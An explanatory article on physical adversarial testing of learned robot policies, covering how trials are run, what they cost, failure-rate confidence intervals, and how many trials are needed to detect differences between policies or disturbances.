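# Cost, throughput and statistical power of physical adversarial robot testing

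## What happens in a physical adversarial test, and what can it be asked to show?

In a physical adversarial test, a person examines a robot by trying to make it fail. The robot runs a *policy*, a learned program that turns camera images and other sensor readings into motion. As the robot works, the tester moves the object it is reaching for, blocks its path or pushes its arm. This is a form of red teaming, a term that *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) traces to military exercises in which one team plays the enemy and looks for weaknesses in a plan. Red teams now also attack language models, where an attempt may require only a line of text. An attempt on a robot takes a person's time, wears the machine and leaves a scene that somebody must reset, so most studies stop after a few dozen attempts.

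### One trial from start to finish

*HyperSim* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a project on training robots with simulated data, includes a test with all the usual parts. A humanoid robot had to lift an object, such as a red plug, out of a deep bin and put it into one of two neighbouring bins. The team fixed 20 starting scenes in advance, each with its own target position and angle and its own clutter, and used the same 20 for every policy. For each run, a person set up the scene and started the policy. Cameras on the robot's head and wrist supplied images ten times a second as the arm reached down for the object. One such run, from the starting scene to success, failure or timeout, is called a *rollout*.

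In the adversarial version, a human operator abruptly moved the plug while the policy was running. The team then recorded whether the gripper had lined up with the plug in its new place and whether the robot had finished the job at the first attempt. The deliberate disturbance is a *perturbation*, and the person who applies it is the *tester*. In an *adversarial trial*, the tester chooses the perturbation to cause failure. After scoring, the *reset* returns the robot and objects to a permitted starting state. A *trial*, the unit a team pays for, is the rollout together with its setup, scoring and reset.

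Each of these steps involves choices that can shift the result. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute's robot-learning group (TRI LBM Team, 2025) set up each scene by laying a picture of it over the live camera image, and the evaluator moved objects until the two matched. The evaluator then ran every policy once from each starting scene, in random order and without knowing which was which, resetting the scene between runs. In *HOST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead randomised the objects' positions and angles, over 20 trials per task.

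The perturbations vary even more. In *RL-100* (2025), people pulled and dragged a towel while a robot was folding it, and twisted by hand against a robot that was unscrewing something. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) allowed testers to make only shifts that left the object visible, on the table and within reach. Its evaluators also discarded any trial in which the object ended up where the robot's skills could not recover it. That rule is sensible for measuring recovery, but it can exclude outcomes that an owner would consider failures. If a shove sends a cup off the table, for example, the trial is left out of both the failure count and the total number of trials.

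A *grader*, who may be a person or a model, must also judge how the rollout went, and graders can disagree about the same rollout. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe three of their group watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate with the empty cup, set it on the table and tip it over. Two scored the run a failure and the third a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing the criteria before the first run and having someone other than the grader write them. The TRI LBM Team gave its evaluators a list of yes/no questions for each task and had other people rescore about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts. The two sets of scores differed on overall success in 2.31% of cases. That difference hardly matters for policies that fail half the time, which is roughly the rate the team aimed for in setting task difficulty, but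 it would obscure a failure rate of one in a hundred.

### Why anyone uses a real robot

Simulated trials are cheap, and an experimenter can repeat them almost exactly, which isn't possible with a real arm. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) replays a simulated robot's actions up to the instant when a block moves or something pushes the arm, so the disturbed and undisturbed runs share the same history. When the replay introduced no disturbance, 283 of 293 runs matched the original bit for bit.

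Teams still test on hardware because the effect of a push depends on physics that simulators approximate badly. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), real materials deform under pressure, friction varies with speed, and a contact can stick, slip or separate, but simulators mostly use point contacts and idealised springs, which can produce unstable grasps and unrealistic motion. Real sensors also add noise and delay, and simulated people usually follow predefined movements with a few basic reactions. All of these differences affect a test in which a person's hand knocks a half-closed gripper.

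The tester also contributes ideas. *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019) used human opponents to train a robot to grasp better. The rationale was that a person who sees the grip and knows how such objects behave can judge which force will pull the object free, even if no programmer has modelled that force. But testers can misjudge which changes matter. Majumdar and colleagues studied a pick-and-place policy trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut its success rate from about 65% to about 10%. A person standing close to the table made almost no difference, though a tester could plausibly have expected that to matter more.

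### Does it happen, how often, and is this one worse?

A team needs different evidence to find out whether a given failure can happen at all, to estimate how often it happens under stated conditions, and to tell whether one policy or condition is worse than another.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, put the difference between existence and frequency in symbols. Let $x$ be a sequence of disturbances, $f(x)$ the course of events that follows from it, and $\psi$ a safety property, such as "the arm never hits the person". *Falsification* is the search for any single $x$ for which $f(x)$ violates $\psi$. *Failure probability estimation* computes

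$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right],$$

the average, over all the disturbances the robot may meet, of a quantity that equals 1 when the property fails and 0 when it holds. The average needs a model of how likely each disturbance is. The search does not.

One failure on video is enough to show that the failure exists. If a manufacturer claims that its robot never drops a cup when someone touches its arm, a recording of one such drop refutes the claim, whether the tester needed two attempts or two hundred. On hardware, neither the scene nor the push repeats exactly, so the same push may not cause a drop the next day, but the recording still refutes the claim. To estimate how often the robot drops the cup, the viewer also needs the number of attempts, which the video leaves out.

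Videos of success have the same weakness. *ARSTAG* (2026) includes sequences in which an operator moves a brick or a screw and the robot grasps it again, and labels them as selected examples, separate from its 40-trial success rate. In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a person pulls a door out of a humanoid's hand four times during a single run, and the robot still gets through the doorway in 45.2 seconds. This shows that the robot can recover, but not how often it would. The four recoveries are closer to one observation than to four, because they share a robot, a door and an opponent and took place in less than a minute. The same paper reports 11 successes in 11 attempts at opening a push door and 12 in 12 for a pull door, but these come from a separate test of approach and opening, repeated on one lab door on one night,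 so they don't give a recovery rate either.

Reporting a frequency requires a count of all the trials and a description of the conditions. *Decompose and Reorganize* (2026) provides both for what it calls adversarial object displacement, in which an operator moves the target away before the robot reaches it, so that the grasp misses and the robot has to look again and replan. Over ten trials per task, the robot succeeded 90% of the time at handing over an object, 50% at packing a screwdriver and 100% at wiping a cup. Without the displacement, its success rates were 100%, 80% and 100%. The test used one operator making one kind of move, so it does not show how often the robot would succeed in everyday use.

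When a test compares two policies under the same harsh conditions, the gap between them is informative even if no kitchen or warehouse ever has conditions that harsh. Dong and colleagues used their moving plug to compare two policies that both started from π0, a large pretrained robot model. The first was trained on ordinary simulated data plus 35 human demonstrations, and it finished the job at the first attempt in 25% of disturbed trials. The second was trained on the same demonstrations plus simulated data in which the target jumps just before the grasp, and its rate was 60%. Those rates are 5 and 12 successes on 20 scenes, so judging the gap requires some statistics.

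### Three failures in twenty trials

If a tester nudges a robot's arm in 20 trials and the robot drops the object in 3, the observed failure rate is 15%. This is an estimate of the robot's actual failure rate under these nudges.

The usual analysis, which Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, set out formally, treats each trial as the toss of a weighted coin. The trial fails with some unknown probability $p$, the *failure rate*. Two assumptions go with this: $p$ stays the same throughout, and the trials are *independent*, meaning that the outcome of one does not alter the chances of the next. The number of failures $k$ in $n$ trials then follows the *binomial distribution*:

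$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If a robot's true failure rate is 15%, it has a 24% chance of failing exactly three of 20 trials. The chance is 6% if the true rate is 5%, and 7% if it is 30%. Three failures fit a rate of 15% best, but they would not be very surprising from a robot that fails twice as often or a third as often.

A *confidence interval* turns this into a range. The standard exact method gives a 95% interval from 3.2% to 37.9%. If the whole 20-trial experiment were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Someone worried about safety may care only about how high the true rate could be, and can put the whole 5% risk of error on that side. This gives a one-sided *upper confidence bound* of 34.4%. At a true rate of 34.4%, a series of 20 trials would produce three or fewer failures only 5% of the time.

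All of this depends on the two assumptions, which laboratories break without noticing. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting scenes. After the lab was reorganised, they ran it again from the same four scenes and it failed all 8 times. If the success rate had still been 65%, the probability of eight straight failures would have been about 2 in 10,000. Something in the room had changed and $p$ had changed with it, so the pooled result of 13 out of 28 would not describe the lab either before or after the move. Results also depended on the starting scene. Before the move, this policy and a rival had always succeeded from three of the five scenes in the full set and mostly failed from another, so repeating one scene five times gives less information about the overall rate than trying five new ones. Adversarial trials add a human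 source of drift, because a tester gets tired or learns which nudge makes the robot fail.

Suppose the team in the example already knows from long undisturbed running that the robot drops things in 5% of trials, and wants to know whether nudging makes it worse. Before testing, the team must choose how many failures in 20 trials will count as evidence. The *false positive rate* is the chance of seeing at least that many failures when nudging makes no difference, and by convention people keep it at or below 5%. A threshold of three failures gives a rate of 7.5%, which is too high, while a threshold of four gives 1.6%. The three failures in the example therefore don't count as evidence that nudging makes the robot worse, although they are triple its usual rate.

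*Power* is the chance that the rule detects a real difference of a stated size. If nudging triples the true failure rate to 15%, the four-failure rule will detect the increase in 35% of experiments. If nudging raises the rate to 30%, the rule will detect the increase in 89% of experiments. A team that reports "no significant effect" after 20 nudges may well have a robot whose failure rate triples when it is nudged.

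Most comparisons are harder than this because both rates are unknown. Kress-Gazit and colleagues could not separate two policies that placed an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 trials, although the policies failed differently. One failed mostly by fumbling the grasp, while the other always picked up the bar but sometimes put it in the wrong place. In the moving-plug trials, the robot finished the job in 12 of 20 trials with the jumping-target data and 5 of 20 without it. If the data made no difference, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small counts, gives about a 5.4% chance of a gap at least that wide, just above the conventional 5% threshold. The gripper lined up with the moved plug in 16 of 20 trials with the data and 6 of 20 without it, a gap that chance would produce less than 0.5% of the time. The evidence that this training helps a robot follow a moving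 object is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it helps the robot finish the job.

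## What does one physical trial cost?

Testing each policy on another 20 scenes might well have settled whether the jumping-target data helps the robot finish its job. Whether a team runs those trials depends on their cost, and different parts of that cost scale differently with the number of trials.

### A cost model

Some costs come only once. The team writes the protocol, calibrates the cameras, chooses the objects and practises the perturbations, and this takes the same effort whether 50 trials follow or 3,000. The other costs recur with every trial. For $n$ trials the total is roughly

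$$C(n) = C_0 + n\,(w\,h + c\,t + q\,R)$$

where

- $C_0$ is the cost of the shared setup;
- $h$ is the person-hours per trial, added up over everyone the trial occupies (tester, safety operator, scorer), and $w$ is the hourly wage;
- $t$ is the robot time per trial, covering the rollout, scoring, reset and a share of any downtime, and $c$ is the hourly cost of owning the robot and housing it;
- $q$ is the chance that a trial breaks something, and $R$ is the average repair bill.

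Setup adds $C_0/n$ to the cost of each trial, which is a lot at 50 trials and very little at 3,000. The recurring cost per trial does not fall as more trials are run. *R2S-Eval* (2026), which compares hardware tests with a simulated substitute, adds up the time operators spend running the robot, placing and resetting objects, monitoring, and recording results. That total grew roughly linearly with the number of tasks or trials.

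$h$ and $t$ are separate in the model because they limit different things. *Active human time* ($h$), the time a person spends working on the test, limits how many trials a given staff can run. *Elapsed robot time* ($t$), the time on the clock, limits how many trials one robot can finish before a deadline. *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA project, reports both for a conventional test in which a person resets the scene and grades the result. One robot station completed 14.8 rollouts an hour, so 100 rollouts took about 6.8 hours. The operator was active for 4 of those hours, and the other 2.8 mostly couldn't be used to run other robots because each station had its own operator.

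One person can sometimes supervise several stations. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a single operator watched three stations built around hobby-grade arms. A one-armed station cost $359 and a two-armed one cost $477. The robots ran by themselves, and the operator stepped in only to reset and score. The team estimated afterwards that this active work took about 10 seconds per rollout, or 7 hours for all 2,520 rollouts, not counting the time spent watching.

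### How long ordinary trials take

The best-known labour figure comes from OpenVLA, an open model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing OpenVLA properly with its rivals took more than 2,500 rollouts on four robot setups at three institutions. People spent over 100 hours resetting scenes, running policies and recording results, or about 2.4 minutes per rollout. The NVIDIA figure in ScaleEvals, 4 active hours per 100 rollouts, also works out to 2.4 minutes each. The match is partly coincidental, because the OpenVLA total includes time spent running the policy and the NVIDIA figure leaves out waiting.

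Other tests are faster. In *RoboDojo* (2026), 180 trials across 18 tasks took 202 minutes including resets, or 67 seconds each, with a standardised reset procedure and the policy running on a nearby computer. But a manual reset alone can take almost that long. *From Rollout to Reset* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 53 seconds for one after tasks such as opening a drawer, putting a lemon inside and closing it again, which adds up to 88 minutes of resetting for 100 trials.

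Part of this spread comes from how exactly the operator restores the scene. The ArmnetBench operators placed objects at random within a permitted range and did not record their positions. The Toyota group's picture-matching method controls the scene much more tightly, but presumably takes longer than a few seconds. A team that saves time on resets may therefore be unable to run two policies from the same start.

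A physical trial can take much longer than its rollout video. *Mulligan* (2026) describes a session in which a robot practised routing a cable 200 times. The session lasted about 5.2 hours, three times the 104 minutes of recorded motion. These runs were for data collection, but evaluations involve the same object placement, resets and operator pauses. Even a robot that practises without human resets loses time between attempts. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) logged every attempt by a small home-built arm to move a cube from a table to a tray and back. About a quarter of the robot's time was spent returning the arm to its starting pose and waiting for the camera system to locate the cube.

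How long a failed trial takes depends on how the robot fails. In the ledger's first session, successful attempts took 18 to 40 seconds, while an attempt that got nowhere could run to the 48-second limit. One policy hovered a centimetre or two above the cube until time ran out, then did the same again. Failures took up 242 of that session's 434 seconds of execution. In later sessions, most failed placements ended early because the gripper let go of the cube beside the tray. An adversarial test tries to produce failures, so its time limit directly affects its budget. For example, a robot that keeps searching for a cup the tester has moved may use all the time allowed.

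The cost of a usable trial should also include the trials that were discarded. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, argues that the energy figure for a successful completion should include the energy spent on failed attempts. The same accounting suits adversarial testing, with usable trials in place of successes. If a team discards one trial in five because the object ended up somewhere the rules exclude, each usable trial takes 25% more time on average than a single run.

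### Heat, wear and breakage

A robot can start to perform worse well before it stops working. Zhou and colleagues ran the same drawer-opening policy through nine batches of 50 trials on a WidowX, a small research arm that costs under $3,500. The first seven batches scored within about ten percentage points of one another. Scores fell after roughly 8 hours of continuous running, which the team attributed to overheated motors. The team now stops the arm for 20 minutes every 6 hours, losing about 5% of robot time. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a game-playing robot, whose hardware errors became more frequent after about five and a half hours. Of the failures recorded, 11 came from hardware and 9 from perception or reasoning.

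Motor heat causes delays and can also raise the failure rate during a test session. If a team tests the undisturbed robot in the morning and the disturbed one after lunch, some of the difference in failure rate may come from hotter motors. Test objects also wear. During the ArmnetBench trials, a carton and the velcro for the cable tasks deteriorated, which may have changed the difficulty of the tasks that used them.

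Hard contact can stop the motors. In one 50-trial run on the WidowX, many attempts ended in a motor fault because the arm hit the scene too hard. The system restarted the motors, repeated those trials and reported only the trials without a fault. This makes sense when measuring a policy's ordinary skill, but in an adversarial test, a motor that cuts out when a person shoves the arm may be the failure the tester is looking for, and repeating the trial would remove it from the count.

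*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) gives rare fault figures for a large group of robots. Over one working day, 96 robots ran 9,834 practice episodes in 660 robot-hours. They had nine hardware faults in the chassis, joints, batteries or sensors, about one every 73 robot-hours or 1,100 episodes. Half of these lasted no more than 8 minutes, and the longest lasted 72. There were also 19 computer and network faults. Together, the hardware, computer and network faults took up 1.3% of robot time. A small laboratory can expect its lost time to vary more from day to day than that average suggests, because a 72-minute fault on its only robot would take up a fifth of a six-hour testing day.

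Published endurance figures for robots with cable- or belt-driven joints depend heavily on what the robot was doing. The arm in *Safe & Accurate at Speed with Tendons* (2023) moved continuously for about 25 days. *TriFinger* (2020) reports that a robot finger moving fast through empty air ran for 79 days before a timing belt broke, and in a second run for 72 days before the shell of a link broke. In *Aero Hand Open* (2026), a 3D-printed hand opened and closed more than 400,000 times over about 90 hours without a cable failing.

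Touching things wears a hand out much sooner. The hand in *ORCA* (2025) grasped a soft object 2,250 times in 2.5 hours without breaking or overheating. But in a longer durability run of the same hand, reported in Abuelsamen's *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), the silicone skin on two fingertips degraded after about 2,000 to 4,000 grasps, and sensor wires on three fingertips snapped after about 4,500 to 7,000. A fresh fingertip could register a touch of 0.05 newtons, while a degraded one needed 6.38. The tendons also need retightening by hand after long use. These problems probably won't arise in a study of 50 trials. A study of 3,000 trials with one or two grasps each could wear through the skin before it finished, leaving the policy with much less sensitive fingertips for the remaining trials.

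Repair prices vary even more than lifetimes. The Aero hand's seven motors cost $208.81, about two-thirds of the price of the whole hand, and its owner can print replacements for broken structural parts. The Shadow Hand, a long-established commercial design, costs more than $100,000 and is difficult to repair, according to *Ruka-v2* (2026), which presents a cheaper competitor. Abuelsamen notes that such six-figure prices come from other people's comparisons, because the maker quotes prices privately.

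Falls add to the cost of testing walking robots. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) describes a light, armless two-legged robot that fell 38 times on concrete and unpaved roads. It had two hardware failures, from loose screws and glue, and after most falls the team had it running again within 3 to 5 seconds. Falls do more damage to heavier robots. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, dropped joints of the kinds used in humanoids from a height of one metre. Bare joints failed after about 20 drops, with jammed gears or damaged structure, while joints in a pad that stiffens on impact still worked after more than 40. The tests used separate joints, so they don't show how many falls a whole robot can survive, but they suggest that a team planning to push over an unpadded, life-size humanoid dozens of times should budget for new joints.

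### What the adversary adds

No one appears to have published a per-trial cost for tests in which a person disturbs a real robot. Papers on such tests give the number of trials and the success rate, and occasionally describe the disturbance in detail, but leave out the hours and the repair bills. The figures above all come from ordinary evaluation, practice or durability runs. An adversarial trial probably costs more, for several reasons.

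The most predictable extra demand of adversarial testing is that the tester must watch continuously. An operator who only resets and scores can watch three robots, as in ArmnetBench, but a tester who has to move a cup just before the robot's fingers close must follow one robot throughout. Active human time then equals elapsed time. At the ScaleEvals pace, 100 trials would occupy a tester for 6.8 hours instead of 4, not counting any time the disturbances add.

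A team can recover some of this time by designing the test differently. In *Imagining Recovery* (2026), the controller freezes the arm at a scheduled moment and prompts the operator, who moves all three objects on the table and then lets the robot continue. The operator no longer needs quick reactions, but the robot stands idle during the move and is never tested on an object moving under its gripper. To simulate collisions, the controller suddenly displaces the arm's own joints, so nobody has to push it, and repeats the identical displacement for each method being compared. This limits the test to the kinds of shove its designers programmed, whereas a person can invent a new one after seeing how the robot holds the cup.

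Disturbed trials also leave more mess. A robot that completes its task leaves the objects somewhere predictable, but a shove can put them on the floor or jam them behind a tray. The practice ledger shows how much time this can take up even without an adversary. Under one of the two scheduling rules that Telrandhe and Sharma compared, people spent 10.4 seconds helping for every successful attempt, including 7.1 seconds dealing with cubes knocked out of reach. One such episode took 130 seconds to fix. A tester who deliberately disturbs objects should expect more of these episodes.

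The contact is also harder, so the breakage rate $q$ is likely to be higher than in ordinary use, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. Finally, some tests need a second person. A tester with one hand beside the gripper is badly placed to operate the emergency stop, and someone trying to make the robot fail is not the ideal judge of whether it did. In a small test, one colleague can both operate the stop and judge the result, but this still doubles the labour for every minute the robot runs.

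### Fifty, 300 and 3,000 trials

Suppose a team wants to test a single arm by moving objects and nudging the gripper. Fifty trials is a typical size for a published study. Three hundred and 3,000 are roughly the numbers of failure-free trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below one in a hundred and one in a thousand. The example uses these inputs:

- **Setup (assumed):** two people and the robot for one eight-hour day.
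- **Robot time per trial (part measured, part assumed):** 5 minutes. About 4 come from the manual baseline in ScaleEvals, and the fifth is an assumed allowance for the disturbance and the messier reset.
- **Staff (assumed):** a tester, plus a colleague who scores and holds the emergency stop, both present throughout. Each costs $50 an hour including overheads.
- **Robot (assumed):** $5 an hour, from a $30,000 station written off over 6,000 hours.
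- **Damage (assumed):** one breakage per 500 trials, with a repair bill of $1,000 and eight working hours of lost robot time.
- **Working day (assumed):** 6 hours of testing, after which the motors cool overnight.

The assumed breakage rate is about twice the hardware fault rate in the 96-robot run, and each breakage is much more serious than most of those faults, which ended within minutes. With these inputs, setup costs $840 and each trial adds about $10.83.

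| | 50 trials | 300 trials | 3,000 trials |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person-hours | 24 | 66 | 516 |
| Robot-hours, including setup and repairs | 13 | 38 | 306 |
| Working days | 2 | 6 | 49 |
| Labour | $1,217 | $3,300 | $25,800 |
| Robot | $65 | $189 | $1,530 |
| Expected repairs | $100 | $600 | $6,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,380** | **$4,090** | **$33,330** |
| **Cost per trial** | **$28** | **$14** | **$11** |

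Setup accounts for about 60% of the total cost of 50 trials, so stopping there is poor value on price alone. Running 300 trials instead provides six times as much data for three times the cost. Beyond 300, the cost per trial falls much less, and 3,000 trials cost about eight times as much as 300.

The $100 for repairs in the smallest study is an average that no team will actually pay. There is about a 90% chance that nothing breaks, in which case the study costs about $1,280. If something does break, the study costs at least $2,300 and the team loses a day. A laboratory with one robot and a conference deadline may reasonably stop testing sooner than the expected cost alone would justify.

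The total depends most on staffing and repair costs. If one person can safely do both jobs during the trials, 3,000 trials cost about $20,800 instead of $33,300. If the arm carries an expensive hand and the average repair costs $10,000, the total with two people rises to about $87,300, most of it for repairs. The hourly charge for the robot has little effect on the total in either case, so buying a cheaper arm saves money mainly by lowering repair bills.

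Time may be a tighter limit than money. Three thousand trials take 49 working days, or nearly ten weeks, and the developers may well have replaced the policy under test by then. A second robot would roughly halve the wait but leave the labour bill at about $25,800, because each robot needs its own tester and safety operator while people apply the disturbances by hand.

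## How many trials do studies run, and what differences can they detect?

A published robot study typically runs fifty trials in total, but researchers usually split them among several tasks and policies, so each reported success rate is based on far fewer. Two audits from 2026 counted the trials behind each rate, though both cover ordinary evaluation of learned policies, not adversarial tests.

### Ten to twenty trials per condition

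*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reviewed 13 well-known papers on policies that turn images and instructions into robot motion. The papers typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, meaning one policy on one task in one setting. None gave confidence intervals or compared policies on matched trials. The count per condition can be small even when the total is large. Google's RT-2 was tested in about 6,000 trials overall, but only about 10 to 15 per task.

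Abuelsamen surveyed 113 papers on robot hands with several fingers, 89 of which report experiments on hardware. Nineteen of the 89 give no trial count. Thirty-nine give a count per condition, most often 10, with a median of 15. Another 24 give only a total, between 12 and 750, and a total alone isn't enough to calculate an interval for any single rate. The figure of 19 may be too high, because Abuelsamen's first pass found 34 papers without a count and a second reading found counts in 15 of them. The two audits share some papers, such as the one on π0, so they are not independent evidence.

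Nobody seems to have similarly audited experiments in which people disturb the robot, but the studies described earlier are no larger. Dong and colleagues ran 20 moving-plug trials per policy, *Decompose and Reorganize* ran 10 displaced-object trials per task, and others showed only selected runs.

Success rates measured over 10 or 20 trials are very uncertain. For a robot that succeeds in 70% of trials, Arkhangelskiy gives a 95% interval of 40% to 89% with 10 trials and 48% to 86% with 20. With 50 trials, the same calculation gives 56% to 81%.

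Toyota's robot-learning group ran 50 hardware rollouts for every combination of task, policy and condition, or 1,800 in all, for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, later published in *Science Robotics*. The group mainly wanted to know whether a policy trained on hundreds of tasks and then fine-tuned on one would beat a policy trained on that one task alone. It made 13 such comparisons on hardware, some with unfamiliar objects or on a different robot station, but none with a person disturbing the robot. Success rates distinguished the two policies in 6 of the 13 comparisons, and the fine-tuned policy did better in all six. It also did better when the group pooled the results over tasks.

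Even 50 rollouts per policy left more than half of the individual comparisons undecided. Abuelsamen quotes the Toyota group's warning of a significant risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise", and sample-size calculations support that concern.

### The number of trials needed to compare two rates

Suppose a team runs $n$ trials without a disturbance and $n$ with it, and the true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$. If the team repeated the whole experiment many times, the observed gap between the two rates would vary around the true gap with a standard error of

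$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

A two-sided test with a 5% false positive rate declares a difference when the observed gap is larger than $z_a = 1.96$ standard errors. For the test to succeed in 80% of experiments, the true gap has to be larger than that threshold by another $z_b = 0.84$ standard errors. Setting $p_1 - p_2 = (z_a + z_b)\,SE$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{(z_a + z_b)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

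The formula gives the number of trials in each group, so the study needs twice as many in total. If the undisturbed robot succeeds 90% of the time, detecting a drop to 60% takes about 29 trials per group. A drop to 70% takes 59, and a drop to 80% takes 197. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two success rates, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of trials. It somewhat underestimates the trials needed when groups are small, and a standard correction raises the 29 to about 38.

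The same formula can be used to find the smallest drop in success rate that a study of a given size can reliably detect. Starting from 90% success, 50 trials per group give 80% power to detect a fall to about 68%. With 20 trials per group, the success rate has to fall to about 54% for the same power, and with 10, to about 39%. In a study this small, a difference that would convince most people watching can still miss the usual 5% significance threshold. If a robot succeeds in 9 of 10 undisturbed trials and 4 of 10 disturbed ones, Fisher's exact test gives a 5.7% chance of a gap at least that wide when the disturbance has no effect.

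The result for the displaced screwdriver in *Decompose and Reorganize* is much less clear. The success rate fell from 80% to 50% when the screwdriver was displaced, but if each figure comes from ten trials, a gap that wide would appear by chance about 35% of the time. The displacement may well have lowered the success rate, but confirming a fall of that size would take about 36 trials in each group.

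Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. If two policies have true success rates of 50% and 70% and each is tested 20 times, the study has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference. The observed gap must be at least about 30 points to be statistically significant, so every significant result will overstate the true gap of 20 points. If journals and conferences prefer significant results, published gaps will be too large on average, even if every team analyzes its data correctly.

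Comparing low failure rates costs far more. Telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 3% takes about 770 trials per group, even though the second robot fails three times as often. Detecting a difference depends roughly on how many failures the team sees. In 770 trials each, the two robots would fail about 8 and 23 times. In 29 trials each, robots that succeed 90% and 60% of the time would fail about 3 and 12 times. At the prices in the earlier cost example, the two groups of 770 would cost about $17,500 and take five working weeks. A nudge that raises the failure rate from 5% to 15% also triples it, but a team can detect that with about 138 trials per group.

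### Running both policies on the same scenes

A team can often use fewer trials if it runs both policies from each starting scene and compares the results scene by scene. *McNemar's test* uses only the scenes where one policy succeeds and the other fails, because the rest don't show which policy is better. Let $b$ be the number of scenes where only the first policy succeeds and $c$ the number where only the second does. If the policies are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, and the test checks whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance would plausibly explain.

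In the energy-bar experiment by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, two policies each ran twice from each of ten starting scenes, which makes 20 pairs. The paper lists the scenes from which each policy failed. The policies had different outcomes in 7 of the 20 pairs. Only the first succeeded in 3 of those pairs, and only the second in 4, the most even split possible with seven disagreements.

The number of pairs a study needs depends on the gap $\delta$ between the two success rates and on the share of pairs $\pi_d$ in which the policies disagree:

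$$n_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{\left[z_a\sqrt{\pi_d} + z_b\sqrt{\pi_d - \delta^2}\right]^2}{\delta^2}.$$

To detect a 20-point gap in success rate, Abuelsamen recommends 57 pairs, assuming that the two policies' outcomes differ in 30% of pairs. That is 114 rollouts, compared with 182 for two separate groups with success rates of 50% and 70%. If outcomes differ in only 20% of pairs, 37 pairs are enough. If they differ in 50% of pairs, as they would at those two success rates if the scene had no influence on the outcome, the study needs 96 pairs, or 192 rollouts, and pairing saves nothing.

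The 30% is an assumption because, according to Abuelsamen, the literature on robot hands does not report disagreement rates. The energy-bar policies disagreed 35% of the time, which would raise the requirement to 67 pairs. That was one small experiment with a gripper, but it suggests that the assumption is about right. Even with pairing, small gaps take many trials to detect. Arkhangelskiy lists a requirement of 600 to 1,500 pairs for a 5-point gap, but the same formula, printed beside those figures, gives about 310 to 780.

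A paired test requires the outcome of each pair, but most papers publish only totals. In the moving-plug test, for example, the two policies finished the job from 12 and 5 of the same 20 scenes. If the weaker policy never succeeded where the stronger one failed, the policies disagreed on seven scenes, all in the stronger one's favor, and equally good policies would produce a split that uneven 1.6% of the time. If the two never succeeded on the same scene, the split was 12 to 5 and the chance is 14%, and the totals are consistent with either case. Publishing results rollout by rollout, as the Toyota group has done in *Data from* (2026), takes almost no extra work and lets readers check more than the totals.

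Pairing also suits a test of one policy with and without a disturbance. A shove will seldom make a run succeed that would otherwise have failed, so most disagreements should go the same way, and the disagreement rate should be not much larger than the difference in success rates. Pairing works best if the disturbance is the same each time. A person can restore a scene from a photograph but can't repeat a shove exactly, and the variation between shoves adds disagreements unrelated to the policies. *Imagining Recovery* avoids this variation by using a programmed joint displacement.

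Changes elsewhere in the room can affect results even when the objects are matched. Arkhangelskiy tested four policies that moved items from one bin to another, with the external camera sometimes on the same side as the destination bin and sometimes on the opposite side. GR00T N1.6's completion rate was 58% with the camera on the same side and 36% with it on the opposite side. If a team tested two equally good policies on different days and someone moved the camera in between, the team could easily publish a 22-point difference caused by the camera.

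Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that evaluators run all the policies in one session, alternate between them, and not know which one is running. They also recommend that the people who gave the training demonstrations not be the evaluators, because demonstrators know how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds. In their view, papers should report when the trials took place, how the starting scenes relate to the training data, and the number of successes and trials, not just a percentage.

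The same success rates can support very different conclusions depending on the number of runs. In a pancake-flipping test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 runs and another in 11 of 17. They calculated an 11% probability that the second policy was better. With ten times as many runs and the same success rates, there would be almost no doubt that the first was better. Their recommendations do not include a minimum number of trials. By the two-group formula, a study would need about 84 runs per policy to detect a gap of this size reliably.

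Running that many trials on one task leaves less time for others. Abuelsamen argues that reviewers would have to start rewarding 57 matched trials on one task over 20 unmatched trials on each of five. The Toyota results suggest a compromise, because pooling trials across tasks revealed differences between policies that could not be detected on single tasks. Twenty trials on each of five tasks make 100 per policy, which is enough to detect a moderate difference in average performance but not to show which task it comes from.

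### Testing ten kinds of disturbance

An adversarial study usually involves more than one comparison. A tester might try ten disturbances, such as nudging the arm, moving the target and blocking the camera, and want to know which ones worsen the robot's performance.

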